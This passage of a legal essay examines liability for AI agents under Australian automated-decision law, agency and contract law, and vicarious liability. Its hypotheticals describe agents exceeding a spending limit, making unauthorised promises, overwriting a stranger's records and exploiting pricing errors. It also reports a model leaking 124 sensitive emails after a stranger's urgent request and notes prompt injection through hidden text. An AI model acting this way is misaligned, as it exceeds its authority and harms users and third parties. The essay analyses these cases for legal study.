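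The new Act deals with this by having a human make the judgment in advance. Suppose the instrument provides that the CEO is never satisfied with a claim that arrives after the deadline, and the program rejects a claim because it is three days late. Someone did form the necessary view, but about late claims in general and without knowing of this one. On this reading, the law deems very little, because the program only finds a fact and the CEO's standing opinion determines the outcome. Similarly, the Australian High Court in *Davis* thought a minister could decide in advance to ignore requests that failed an objective test.

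This account fails when the program makes an error. If the program misreads a date and rejects a claim that was in time, the CEO's standing opinion does not cover the rejection, because that opinion concerned late claims. Nobody was ever dissatisfied with this claim. The law still treats the rejection as the CEO's action, but the state of mind behind it is entirely fictional. This fiction is useful because it gives the claimant something to appeal against. Without it, she might face the argument on which the taxpayer lost in *Pintarich*.

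It is less clear how far the fiction extends. Misfeasance in public office, a civil claim for deliberate abuse of power, requires an official who knew that she was acting unlawfully or did not care. The phrase "for all purposes" applies to the action taken, and it would be strange to read it as also making the CEO a knowing wrongdoer because a program misread a date. Lord Hoffmann warned in *Meridian* that an act attributed under one rule is not thereby attributed under every other, and the same principle applies here. The CEO's deemed satisfaction should count only for the purposes of the rejection.

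The decision-tree requirement also limits what an AI agent could do under this Act. A language model might read the date off a photographed invoice, because the date is an objective fact even if the model sometimes misreads it. It could not make its own assessment of a family's hardship, because no list of circumstances and fixed results could describe that process. The requirement is weaker because it depends on whether the CEO is satisfied that a circumstance is objective enough. A confident CEO with a persuasive supplier might be satisfied too easily, and a court would then review the CEO's opinion of the software, which is harder to overturn than a plain error of law.

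### The government's case and its critics

The department argues mainly that the agency handles more than 660,000 claims a day, many already with the help of computers, and could not process them by hand. Express authority gives that practice a firm legal basis. The department also points out that people keep the same appeal rights they would have against a human's decision, and that any notice of a decision made by a computer program must mention the program. After disability groups objected to the bill, the government agreed to publish certain arrangements at least seven days before they start. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) presents this as giving people time to understand them. The department's summary of the last round of changes in August, *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing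 the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), lists none on automation.

People with Disability Australia asked Parliament in its *Supplementary Paper* (2026) to prohibit all automated decisions in the scheme. Brennan and colleagues would allow them for purely factual questions, and for discretion only where the result clearly benefits the person. They argue that people's disabilities and circumstances vary too much for fixed categories, and that Parliament can strike down the minister's instrument but not the CEO's. They also note that the government's original examples all involved rejecting claims. The revised memorandum includes an approval, the equipment claim, but still describes programs rejecting claims that exceed a plan's budget.

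An article from the University of Technology Sydney (2026) warned that the bill would let a computer decide a person's support needs and access to funding. The department replies, in effect, that it left new-style support plans off the list because it had not yet worked out how automation would fit. The Act as passed does leave them off, but the minister can add them later, and critics object that Parliament gave away this power before anyone could describe the system.

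Their worry about discretion seems weaker now than when they first read the bill, because the instrument is supposed to send every truly discretionary case to a human. Their worry about correction is stronger. The CEO can replace a program's decision that is not "correct or preferable" and backdate the new one to the original date so that the person loses nothing, but no one else in the agency may use this power. If programs decided all 660,000 daily claims and got one in 10,000 wrong, the CEO would have 66 mistakes a day to correct. Brennan and colleagues add that the CEO has no duty even to consider a request.

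The department defends the restriction as a way of keeping responsibility at the top. These are the only powers the statute expressly forbids the CEO to delegate. The restriction makes one person answerable for the system but limits how many people can fix its errors. Parliament could have avoided this conflict by keeping the decision to automate with the CEO and letting trained staff correct individual results.

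Brennan and colleagues also feared that the Act would prevent internal review, because the disability statute bars the CEO from reviewing a decision that the CEO was involved in making. But according to the memorandum, a specific subsection allows the CEO to review a decision that is the CEO's only because of the deeming rule. Although the CEO is then legally reviewing their own decision, a human is looking at the case for the first time, as the claimant wanted.

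The CEO must take all reasonable steps to ensure that programs take only actions the CEO could lawfully take, for example by testing them and getting legal advice. Under the validity clause, however, failing to take those steps does not invalidate what a program did. The department reasonably wants thousands of daily decisions to be safe from challenge on this ground, because people depend on the payments. But a claimant who proves that nobody tested the program must still show what was wrong with the decision in her own case, and she is the person least able to see inside the system. A decision can also be unlawful even if the CEO took every reasonable step.

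None of these safeguards applies where a human formally makes the decision with a computer's help, because the department considers that such help generally needs no statutory authority. Under the plan Brennan and colleagues describe for I-CAN, the scheme's new tool for assessing support needs, an assessor interviews the disabled person and enters the answers, and the tool generates the funding. The assessor cannot change the result and can only ask for a new assessment with different inputs. An agency spokesperson said that this was not an automated system because trained people would carry out the assessments. If the plan goes ahead in that form, no deeming provision will be needed because a human will formally be the decision-maker, even though that person will have little say in the outcome.

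### A rival bill and a promised framework

In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of the Australian Parliament, introduced a bill to set one standard for automated decisions across the federal government. Her announcement, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, describes duties to disclose where the government uses such systems, oversight of high-risk decisions by humans who can override them, and a right to quick review. She pointed to the algorithm that, for most of a year, made the final decisions on funding for older people's care. She said the government's eventual fix lets humans intervene only when a result is "clearly incorrect".

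Section 6A names the person responsible and leaves that person to decide what precautions to take, whereas Chaney's bill starts with the precautions. *Automated Decision-Making in Government* (Chaney 2026), the policy paper behind the bill, calls for mandatory "decision-level controls", with rules that scale with risk. A right to have a human override a bad result would help most claimants more than a statutory declaration that the Secretary made it. Defining "high-risk" is the harder task, because rejecting a late claim can seem trivial yet leave someone without a carer for a fortnight. Chaney also reports that more than 80 per cent of the people she surveyed were uncomfortable with government systems deciding about them, but she consulted these people herself, so the figure may not reflect the country's views.

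The bill has little chance without government support. The Kyabram Free Press' *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* reports that the government was unlikely to back the bill because it was working on its own version, and quotes a spokesperson as saying the Attorney-General's Department was still consulting widely. The royal commission on Robodebt had recommended a common legal framework in July 2023, and the department consulted on one in late 2024. By May 2026, according to Brennan and colleagues, it had published no results. Meanwhile, legislatures continue to authorise automated decisions. New Zealand enacted its own welfare statute in June 2026, and its Parliament's page on the *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026) presents automated decision-making as the way to make the system more efficient.

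### Deemed drivers

Road law uses the same technique for private companies. A driverless taxi that runs a red light breaks a rule written for drivers, but it has no driver. Section 545.453 of the Texas Transportation Code, as enacted in 2017, treats the owner of an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator while the system is engaged, whether or not the owner is inside. This applies only when deciding whether the vehicle complied with traffic and motor vehicle laws. The police can therefore ticket the owner, but an injured pedestrian has to rely on other law for compensation. Ownership of the system could also be disputed if a customer buys the car but only licenses the software.

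Under Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it designates a company that will be responsible for how the vehicle drives, so responsibility is assigned before the vehicle is on the road. The company must be of good repute, have sound finances and be capable of meeting its obligations. While the vehicle drives itself, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives, though not for matters such as a lack of insurance. The company is not prosecuted in that person's place, but regulators can fine it, order it to put things right, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. A 2018 statute makes the insurer compensate victims in most cases.

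The British scheme is the more convincing of the two because it does more than deem a company responsible. Regulators check that the named company can answer for the vehicle, whereas section 6A makes a department responsible for a benefits refusal without requiring it to prove its competence first. Mistakes are also easier to notice with cars, since an accident tends to leave damage and witnesses, while a wrongly refused claimant may not realise that anything has gone wrong.

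### The tenant and the landlord

If the council's rent scheme had a provision modelled on section 6A, with the director of housing in place of the Secretary, the tenant would know that the director was responsible for defending the overnight refusal. The council could not reply that no decision existed. Neither the Carltona principle nor ordinary agency law could give her that certainty.

The tenant would still need an explanation. The director cannot give one, because she never had reasons for the refusal, and the provision does not require the council to keep the agent's log. Even under the disability scheme's better rules, the tenant would learn only that a program had refused her, not that it had misread her payslip. Another law might entitle her to reasons, and the council might then have to reconstruct them from whatever records the software company kept. If somebody noticed the error,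 and the council's statute also copied the power to substitute decisions, an official could grant the claim and backdate it to the night of the refusal.

The provision barely helps the landlord. The agent's promise to cover the rent was not a decision on a claim. The disability scheme's broader wording covers anything "related to making a decision", including notices, and might cover an email that told him about the refusal. It probably does not cover a promise of money that the statute gives the council no power to make. Some countries have separate statutes that attribute contracts made by computer, but those concern a different question. The deeming provision is even less likely to cover the overwritten tenancy records, because damaging a stranger's files is not the exercise of any statutory power.

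## Agency and contract law: when an AI agent binds the party using it

The landlord in the rent example has an email promising that the council will cover his tenant's rent. If a member of staff had written it, the landlord's lawyer would turn to the law of agency, which determines when one person's words or actions legally bind another.

### Principal, legal agent and third party

American courts often follow the Restatements, which are summaries of the common law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under the definition of agency in the *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), the principal and the legal agent must agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control.

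Control here means a right to give instructions. DeMott illustrates this in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* with *Batzel v Smith*, in which a website published a message accusing a woman of owning looted paintings. She sued the site's operator and its commercial sponsor. The sponsor had paid the operator $8,000 and may have hoped to benefit, but their agreement gave the sponsor no say over what the site published. The judges all agreed that the operator was not the sponsor's agent.

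A legal agent must be loyal to the principal, obey lawful instructions and stay within the authority the principal gave. A private legal agent remains a separate party who can owe damages for exceeding that authority, unlike a civil servant acting as the minister's alter ego. The law also protects the third party who deals with the legal agent. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, point out that if the rules always favoured principals, a principal could keep the profitable contracts and disown the bad ones, and nobody could safely rely on an agent.

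### Actual authority, apparent authority and ratification

Suppose a firm tells its buyer, a human employee, that she may spend up to $500 per order, and she then orders $5,000 worth of office chairs. Whether the firm must pay depends on her authority and on what the firm does next.

The buyer's actual authority covers whatever she reasonably believes the firm wants, based on what it has told or shown her, even if that goes beyond the literal instruction. Desai and Riedl imagine an assistant whose boss tells him at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning. He pays FedEx $150, although the post office would have charged $75. Nobody mentioned a courier or a price, but he had implied authority to choose FedEx because that was a reasonable reading of the instruction. The buyer can't make the same argument, because $500 is a clear limit.

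An employee has apparent authority to buy for a firm if the supplier reasonably believes she has authority and the firm's conduct caused that belief. If the firm made her head of purchasing and paid for her earlier large orders, it cannot rely on a private limit that the supplier knew nothing about. DeMott gives the example of Thomas Edison's record company, which privately told its agent to hire singers on terms that made their pay depend on each recital's takings. The agent instead promised them unconditional fees, as was normal in the music business, and the court held the company to his promise.

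The supplier would have a weaker case if it had seen only the buyer's email address. In *CSX Transportation v Recovery Express* (2006), a man arranged to buy old railway cars, using an email address that Recovery Express had given him on its domain. His cheque for about $115,000 bounced, and the seller sued Recovery Express for the money. The judge rejected the claim, remarking that if a company email address were enough to show authority, even a night watchman who had one could sign the same contracts as the president.

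Even if the buyer had neither kind of authority, the firm can approve the purchase afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. If it learns what she ordered and decides to keep the chairs, it must pay the full price, because it cannot ratify only the first $500.

The buyer may also be personally liable for the overspending. If the firm has to pay because of her apparent authority, it can claim its loss from her, since she broke her duty to stay within the limit. If the firm does not have to pay, the supplier can usually sue her for claiming an authority she did not have.

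### Software as the user's instrument

Now suppose the firm replaces the buyer with an AI agent and gives it the same limit. DeMott, who was the Restatement's principal drafter, explains that a computer program cannot be a legal agent because it is not a legal person. Lack of intelligence alone would not disqualify it, since a child too young to make a binding contract of his own can still make one for an adult. But a program cannot consent or owe loyalty, so the common law treats it as its user's instrument, like a typewriter or a fax machine.

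If the AI agent is only an instrument, the firm must pay for the chairs. A limit on authority helps a principal when a second person has exceeded it, and here there is no second person. The firm itself has ordered $5,000 of chairs, much as if a clerk had typed an extra zero. DeMott writes that an unexpected malfunction leaves the user in the same position as the failure of any other equipment. The firm is therefore worse off than it was with a human buyer, because it cannot argue that the supplier should have checked the buyer's authority, and it has no buyer to sue.

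The comparison with a typewriter is strained because DeMott was describing programs that trade within constraints set in advance, whereas an AI agent works out for itself how to reach a goal and can choose the supplier. But the rule that binds the firm doesn't depend on the comparison. The firm chose to buy this way and takes the savings, while the supplier sees only an order. Courts generally interpret an order by what it would convey to a reasonable reader, so the firm's private intentions matter little. Some businesses accept this without litigation. Desai and Riedl mention an entrepreneur who honoured the wrong prices that his AI customer-service software had quoted.

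### Electronic agents and the UN model law

Legislatures have confirmed that people can make contracts through machines. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has enacted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts "without review or action by an individual". An electronic agent is not a legal agent under the Act, and the official commentary describes it as a machine that its user employs as a tool. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew about it or read the terms.

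The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) went further in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024. The Model Law is a template with no legal force until a country enacts it. It expressly covers non-deterministic systems, which can give different outputs for the same input, as most AI agents can. In the accompanying guide, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that the drafters avoided the word "decision" because it might imply that a machine has a will. Australia's section 6A, by contrast, refers to decisions that a program makes.

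Article 7 lets the parties agree on their own procedure for attribution, for example by accepting the rules of a trading platform. Otherwise the law attributes the system's action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". Under the guide, a court should look for the person with the strongest link to the action, considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. That person need not have known about the action, and cannot escape attribution merely because the result was unexpected. Article 7 leaves liability to other law.

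Article 8, which a country can leave out, covers unexpected results. It prevents the other party from relying on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The firm that accidentally bought $5,000 of chairs would probably fail to show that the supplier knew or should have known, because an order of that size looks ordinary to a furniture supplier. It would have a better chance if its AI agent had ordered 5,000 chairs for an office that the supplier knew had ten employees.

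The first condition may become harder to meet. A firm that has read about AI agents making strange purchases would struggle to argue that the next one was unforeseeable. A court could find that the firm should have expected errors in general but not this particular one, but the article does not specify how specific the expectation must be. UNCITRAL encourages businesses to settle such matters by contract. In May, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) were drafting standard terms for this purpose in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, but the European Law Institute had not yet approved the draft.

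### Quoine v B2C2

The best-known judgment on contracts between machines is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the standing orders that kept its market going. In April 2017 its staff changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed those orders. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, and the number of available orders fell.

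Six days later, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed the currency ether could no longer cover their loans. It automatically placed orders to buy ether for them at the best available price. That price came from the trading firm B2C2, whose software was offering ether at about ten bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate. Maxime Boonen, a B2C2 director, had programmed ten bitcoin as a fallback so that the software would always have a price to use. In 13 trades B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

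Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the customers had made a mistake. A contract can fail for this reason if one side was mistaken about a term and the other knew it. Singapore courts can also intervene if the other side only should have known, but behaved unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 had known about the trades when they happened. Quoine asked the court to imagine the traders meeting face to face just before the deal. The majority refused, because the parties had chosen to trade through programs so that they would not have to review each deal.

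The majority looked instead at the programmer. B2C2's software was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so its behaviour reflected choices Boonen had made earlier. The judges asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken person would accept his price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. They considered what he knew from when he wrote the program until the contract was made. If he had learned of Quoine's fault in that time and left his software running to profit from it, that would have counted against B2C2.

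Boonen passed this test. The trial judge had found that he chose the price mainly to protect B2C2 and thought it unlikely that anyone would pay it. The appeal judges said he would have had to foresee a "perfect storm" to expect otherwise. They also held that the customers were mistaken only about how reliably the exchange would work, not about a term of the contracts. Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2 by reversing the trades. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. According to the Singapore Law Review, he thought a court could set a contract aside if the mistake would be obvious to a reasonable person.

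### When no programmer foresaw the output

The majority's method assumes that someone's earlier choices explain the output. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose mental state should count when those choices don't explain it. Suppose a firm tells an AI agent to buy office equipment cheaply. Overnight, the agent finds $1,200 laptops on sale for $12 because the seller's pricing software has failed, and it orders 50. The model's developer wasn't thinking about laptops, and the employee who wrote the instructions was thinking about the budget. If the court looks only for a programmer who foresaw the mistake, the firm may keep the laptops, even though a human buyer who noticed the error and said nothing would probably lose the deal.

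Low and Mik, whom the court quoted, had warned that automated traders might become immune from the law of mistake. The majority replied that a programmer need only have had a type of mistake in mind, without foreseeing the details. That reasoning still applies if the firm told its AI agent to look for pricing errors and exploit them. The rule about leaving a program running also still applies if an employee saw the first order and let the agent place 49 more. It is harder to say that someone who merely asked for low prices should have foreseen the error and that they behaved unconscionably.

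The AI agent may even have written in its log that the price looked like an error. If a human buyer had known this, agency law would normally attribute her knowledge to the firm. But the law cannot do the same for an AI agent while it treats the agent as an instrument, because an instrument has no knowledge to attribute. The instrument theory, which worked against the firm that bought too many chairs, therefore protects a firm that profited from someone else's error.

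UNCITRAL considered a rule for inferring a person's state of mind from how the system was designed and put into operation, but left the matter to judges. Article 8 handles the laptop sale better than the majority's test does. Its test is what the buyer could reasonably be expected to have known about the seller's expectations, and a buyer who saw a price of $12 should have known that the seller did not expect to sell at that price. Mance's approach would probably lead to the same result. Neither approach gives an advantage to the party whose staff paid less attention.

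### The dispute over agency law

Even if an AI agent cannot be a legal agent, agency law might help people decide how to control one. Kolt uses agency law and the economic theory of delegation to identify where problems will arise. In one example, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction does not say which methods are off limits, when the agent should ask for permission or whether it may pass work to other agents. Employers deal with similar problems by paying commission, supervising staff and threatening to sue them. Kolt doubts that these remedies will work well on systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret.

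Desai and Riedl agree that threats are useless against software, but they think engineers have better tools. They treat agency law as a list of goals to meet and harms to avoid, then look for technical ways to satisfy it. Much online trade already runs through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another and can refuse requests outside set limits. A payment service could reject the $5,000 order. The supplier's system could also check the AI agent's limit before accepting, whereas a supplier dealing with a human buyer has to guess her limit from her job title. Desai and Riedl would also have developers train models to avoid conflicts of interest, since computer scientists' theory of agents has no equivalent of a duty of loyalty.

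This is convincing for purchases, where a second system can check a number. It is less helpful when an AI agent emails a landlord, because no payment service can stop the agent from making a careless promise. Desai and Riedl also rely on sellers having to cooperate before an AI agent can buy anything. But Kolt describes OpenAI's Operator, an early AI agent, as typing and clicking in a web browser much as a person does, so a seller may not know that it is dealing with an AI agent.

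In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue that the agency relationship, its duties and the means of enforcing them all fail to carry over to AI agents. They cite tests of 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. In another study, someone other than an AI agent's owner told it that a request was urgent, and it disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data. Cheong and colleagues add that an AI agent has no money or reputation to lose, and that the rules making employers liable for their staff are a poor fit for AI agents.

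Their evidence is a good reason not to trust an AI agent as one would trust a solicitor. It does not help a firm avoid paying for the chairs, because the supplier's claim is against the firm and does not depend on whether the AI agent was loyal or competent. The findings about unreliable models may also become outdated quickly as models improve. Cheong and colleagues' point about the relationship should last longer, because better models will not reduce the number of companies that influence what an AI agent does.

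### Several principals

Agency law usually starts with one principal who gives instructions and one legal agent who follows them. An AI agent takes direction from its user and also from the firms that built and run it, often through standing instructions the user never sees. Cheong and colleagues note that strangers can influence the agent too, by hiding commands in text it reads, a technique called prompt injection.

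*AI Agents’ Shadow Principals* (Lee, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for the developers who design, build and market AI agents. These developers have a persistent and mostly hidden influence over what an agent does while it supposedly acts for the user alone. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term more broadly, to include platforms and advertisers.

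Suppose a shopper asks an AI agent for a good cheap kettle and it buys an expensive one. The shop can hold the shopper to the purchase, and under Article 7 the shopper is clearly the person who used the system. But the shopper cannot tell whether the model's training, a platform's paid promotion or hidden text on the shop's page caused the choice. If a human broker had taken a secret commission, the shopper could sue the broker for disloyalty. With an AI agent, the shopper must first find out which company was responsible, and the companies involved hold most of the evidence.

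The Restatement has some rules for cases with more than one principal. Two people can jointly appoint a legal agent, and a legal agent who acts for both sides of a deal must tell each side that it also acts for the other. A legal agent authorized to appoint a subagent is then responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. None of these rules covers a developer who shaped how the AI agent chose a kettle but never appointed anyone to buy it. Lee would adapt agency law to deal with developers rather than abandon it.

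Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) suggests treating the company that provides the AI agent as the customer's legal agent. Unlike the software, a company can consent, owe loyalty and pay damages. If the provider exceeded its authority, a court might ask whether the customer had ratified the deal. This would restore the protection the customer lost when it replaced its human buyer with software.

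Stanford's idea faces an obstacle because the provider has to agree to act under the customer's control. In *Batzel*, the contract gave the sponsor no such control, and a provider can write terms of service that give the customer none. Desai and Riedl expect those terms to disclaim any promise that the software will work perfectly. A legislature could impose the duties whatever the contract says. Cheong and colleagues point to the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, under which American advisory firms owe their clients duties of loyalty. Without such a statute, Stanford's idea would probably help only customers with enough bargaining power to insist on it.

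### The chairs, the email and the records

The supplier knows which firm ordered the chairs and can sue it. If the firm kept the AI agent's instructions and log, it can find out whether the agent ignored the $500 limit or someone had changed the limit. Under contract law the firm has to pay either way, which gives it a reason to keep these records, but the Model Law does not require it to. Article 9 leaves disclosure duties to other laws, and UNCITRAL accepts that the parties may be unable to get information about a system that someone else runs.

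The landlord's claim based on the email is more doubtful. He could argue, as Edison's singers did, that the council had put the AI agent in a position where such a promise seemed normal. If the court treated the agent as the council's instrument, he would not need to prove authority. Either way, he would have to show that the email formed a contract, perhaps because he agreed not to evict the tenant in return. A public body also usually cannot bind itself to a payment it has no legal power to make. His claim would be stronger if the same email had come from a private company that had guaranteed the rent.

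None of this helps the landlord with the overwritten tenancy records. Apparent authority protects people who rely on what a principal has led them to believe, and the Model Law covers only the making and performance of contracts. He did not agree to the loss of his records or rely on any promise about them. A stranger whose computer the AI agent had damaged would be in the same position, and would not even have an email showing that the council was involved.

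## Vicarious liability and non-delegable duties: who pays for harm

If a council employee had carelessly overwritten the landlord's tenancy records, vicarious liability would make the council pay him for her negligence. He would not have to show that her managers had done anything wrong. The rule does not depend on a contract or a promise, so employers can be liable to strangers. In English law it probably does not apply when an AI agent damages a stranger's computer, although it is the obvious rule to try.

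### Employees, near-employees and the close connection test

The UK Supreme Court last summarised the English rule in *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023). In 1990 an elder of a Jehovah's Witness congregation in south Wales raped a woman who attended its services, and she later sued the organisation. Lord Burrows set out a two-stage test, and a claimant must satisfy both stages.

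The first stage requires the relationship between the wrongdoer and the defendant to be employment or something akin to it. Relevant features include payment, the defendant's control over the work, and how central the work is to the organisation. In *Cox* (2016) a prisoner working in a prison kitchen dropped a bag of rice on a woman's back, and the Ministry of Justice was liable although he was not its employee. In *Barclays Bank* (2020) job applicants alleged that a doctor had sexually assaulted them during medical examinations that the bank had arranged. Because the doctor ran his own practice and charged a fee for each report, he was an independent contractor, and the bank was not vicariously liable.

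At the second stage, the claimant must show that the wrong was closely connected to the work. The court considers whether it can fairly treat the wrong as done in the course of the job, which may include acts the employer would never have permitted. The supermarket chain Morrisons had to pay when an employee at one of its petrol stations followed a customer to his car and attacked him. When an internal auditor published the payroll data of Morrisons staff, the company did not have to pay because he was pursuing a vendetta against it.

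The claimant in BXB lost at the second stage. The court accepted that an elder's role was akin to employment, but found the connection between that role and the rape too weak. Hill Dickinson's *Vicarious liability*, a law firm's note on the case, records that the organisation's greater ability to pay did not justify extending vicarious liability.

### Frolic and detour

American courts call the rule *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer") and ask whether the employee was acting within the scope of employment. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes how they distinguish a detour from a frolic. A van driver who leaves his route to buy a sandwich is on a detour, and his employer still pays if he hits a cyclist on the way. If he takes the van to the seaside for the weekend, he is on a frolic and his employer does not pay. The word "frolic" comes from *Joel v Morison*, an 1834 English case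 about a cart that knocked down a pedestrian.

American employers, like English ones, are generally not liable for the wrongs of independent contractors. Whether a worker is a contractor usually depends on control. A client who specifies only the result and lets the worker choose the method has hired a contractor rather than an employee.

### Why an innocent employer pays

Lawyers usually justify the rule by saying that the employer profits from the work, can afford to pay, and can prevent harm by choosing and supervising its staff well. English judges now rely mainly on the first reason. In *Cox*, Lord Reed gave little weight to the employer's wealth or its control over the worker, and he later noted that English courts had not used deterrence as a reason. Lord Burrows thought the core idea was that a defendant that benefits from the activities of a person integrated into its organisation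 should bear the cost of that person's wrongs.

These reasons apply to AI agents too. The council saves caseworkers' wages, has more money than most landlords, and decides which computers its agent can reach. Prevention may be a better reason here than with people, since a technical block on overwriting files is more reliable than an instruction to a clerk. The obstacle is that vicarious liability formally requires a wrong by someone else.

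### Bird v DP

In Australia the wrongdoer must also be an employee in the strict sense. *Bird v DP (a pseudonym)* (2024) concerned Bryan Coffey, a Catholic assistant priest in Port Fairy, Victoria, who sexually assaulted a five-year-old boy in 1971. The diocese did not employ Coffey, but its bishop had at least as much control over him as an employer would have had. The lower courts held the diocese vicariously liable and awarded $230,000. The High Court of Australia reversed this and refused to extend vicarious liability to relationships akin to employment. MinterEllison's *High Court overturns appellate decision in Bird v DP* reports that one judge, Jacqueline Gleeson, agreed with the result but called the case a "missed opportunity" to develop the law.

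The majority also separated vicarious liability from agency. Agency law attributes the act to the principal, whereas under vicarious liability the act remains the employee's and only the liability passes to the employer. The judges used this distinction to explain an older case in which an insurance company was held liable for slanders by a salesman. He was self-employed, but he had made them while soliciting business as the company's agent.

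A court can attribute an act to someone without first deciding whether the actor did wrong. It cannot attribute a liability that never arose.

### No tort to transfer

Negligence is a tort, a civil wrong for which a court can award damages. Lord Burrows explained in BXB that in vicarious liability the duty is the wrongdoer's, not the employer's. An AI agent owes no duties that it could break, so there is no liability for the council to take over.

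This is why the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement of July 2026 allows vicarious liability for staff who misuse an AI system but not for the system's own failures. If a caseworker sees a warning that the agent is about to replace the landlord's files and carelessly clicks past it, the council is vicariously liable for her negligence. The statement does not bind judges, though Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) expects them to find it persuasive.

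If a clerk carelessly overwrites the records, the council pays, however well it chose and trained her, but if the agent does the same, the landlord has to find a person who was careless. An organisation can therefore reduce its vicarious liability by taking people out of a task, even if the task stays just as dangerous and becomes more profitable.

### When the deployer has promised that care will be taken

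A deployer that was not careless may still have to pay if it owes a non-delegable duty, which is a duty to ensure that care is taken, whoever does the work. Hospitals owe one to patients, schools to pupils and employers to staff. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old girl suffered a severe brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by an outside contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the council owed her such a duty, so hiring the contractor with care was not a defence.

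The Taskforce applied the rule to an NHS trust that buys an AI diagnostic tool and uses it on patients. The trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect, because diagnosis is part of the care it has undertaken to provide. After paying a claim, it can try to recover some of the money from the developer. Mills & Reeve, another law firm, says this discussion is entirely new to the final statement.

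Lawyers describe the scope of this conclusion differently. According to Mishcon de Reya, the holder of the duty is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing AI to be used. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the underlying rule more narrowly, as liability for the negligence of whoever the holder gave the work to. Both accounts lead to the same result if the developer was careless. But suppose the developer, the trust and the doctor all took proper care and the tool still missed a tumour. The trust had to ensure that care was taken, and everyone involved took care. For the patient to win, a court would have to treat the tool's own performance as careless, or hold that a trust using AI must guarantee more than that care is taken.

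Courts may prefer to develop non-delegable duties rather than stretch vicarious liability. Fifteen months after *Bird*, the High Court of Australia decided another case about a priest who had abused a child, in 1969. According to K&L Gates' *AA v The Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church* (2026), the court held that a diocese can breach a non-delegable duty through the deliberate wrong of someone who is not its employee. The harm must have been reasonably foreseeable, and the diocese must have assumed responsibility for the child's safety. Colin Biggers & Paisley (2026) report that, to reach this result, the majority overruled part of the court's 2003 decision, and that two judges dissented.

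That approach avoids having to classify an AI agent as an employee, but it would help few of the people AI agents harm. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe non-delegable duties as rare. The council never took charge of the landlord's property, and a stranger whose computer the council's agent damages may have had no dealings with the council.

### The employee analogy

Some scholars would treat the software as if it were an employee. Lior draws an analogy with *respondeat superior* in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) and argues in *Holding AI Accountable* (2024) that AI has not displaced this or other traditional tort doctrines. In *Employed Algorithms* (2022), Diamantis calls an algorithm "employed" if a company substantially controls it and derives substantial benefits from it. The company would be liable for harm caused by such an algorithm as if a human employee had caused it.

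By that definition the council probably employs its AI agent, since it sets the agent's tasks and saves money on each claim. But the software supplier may also control the agent, for example by replacing the underlying model, and it earns fees from the agent's work. A court might have to treat both as employers and divide the damages between them. Diamantis later proposed criteria for judging such schemes, including explainability, and concluded in *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023) that most of the available liability models failed them.

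*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) answers the usual objection, that an AI system is not a person, by separating an entity's legal status from the attribution of its conduct. Attribution "can operate without status", according to the article as quoted by the law firm Jones Walker. The point is sound, because Roman masters answered for slaves who were not legal persons. But it shows only that legislators or judges could adopt the employee analogy, not that they have. To adopt it, an English judge would have to abandon the requirement that the employee committed a tort, and an Australian judge would also have to overcome *Bird*.

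### When is a machine's conduct wrongful?

Employers do not pay for every harm their staff cause. If a caseworker takes reasonable care and still damages a file, the caseworker has not been negligent and the employer owes nothing. Even if judges accepted the analogy between AI agents and employees, they would therefore need a standard for deciding whether the agent had behaved badly.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that an AI agent's lack of a mind is a smaller obstacle to liability than it seems. Negligence law already compares people's conduct with that of a reasonable person, whatever they were thinking. Where the law does require a guilty state of mind, it often does so to protect human freedom. For example, American public figures who sue for defamation must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly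 disregarded the truth, because a stricter rule might deter people from speaking. Software has no such freedom to protect, so Ayres and Balkin would judge it by objective standards and, where necessary, presume that it intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions. They add that, in general, replacing a human agent with an AI agent should not reduce anyone's duty of care.

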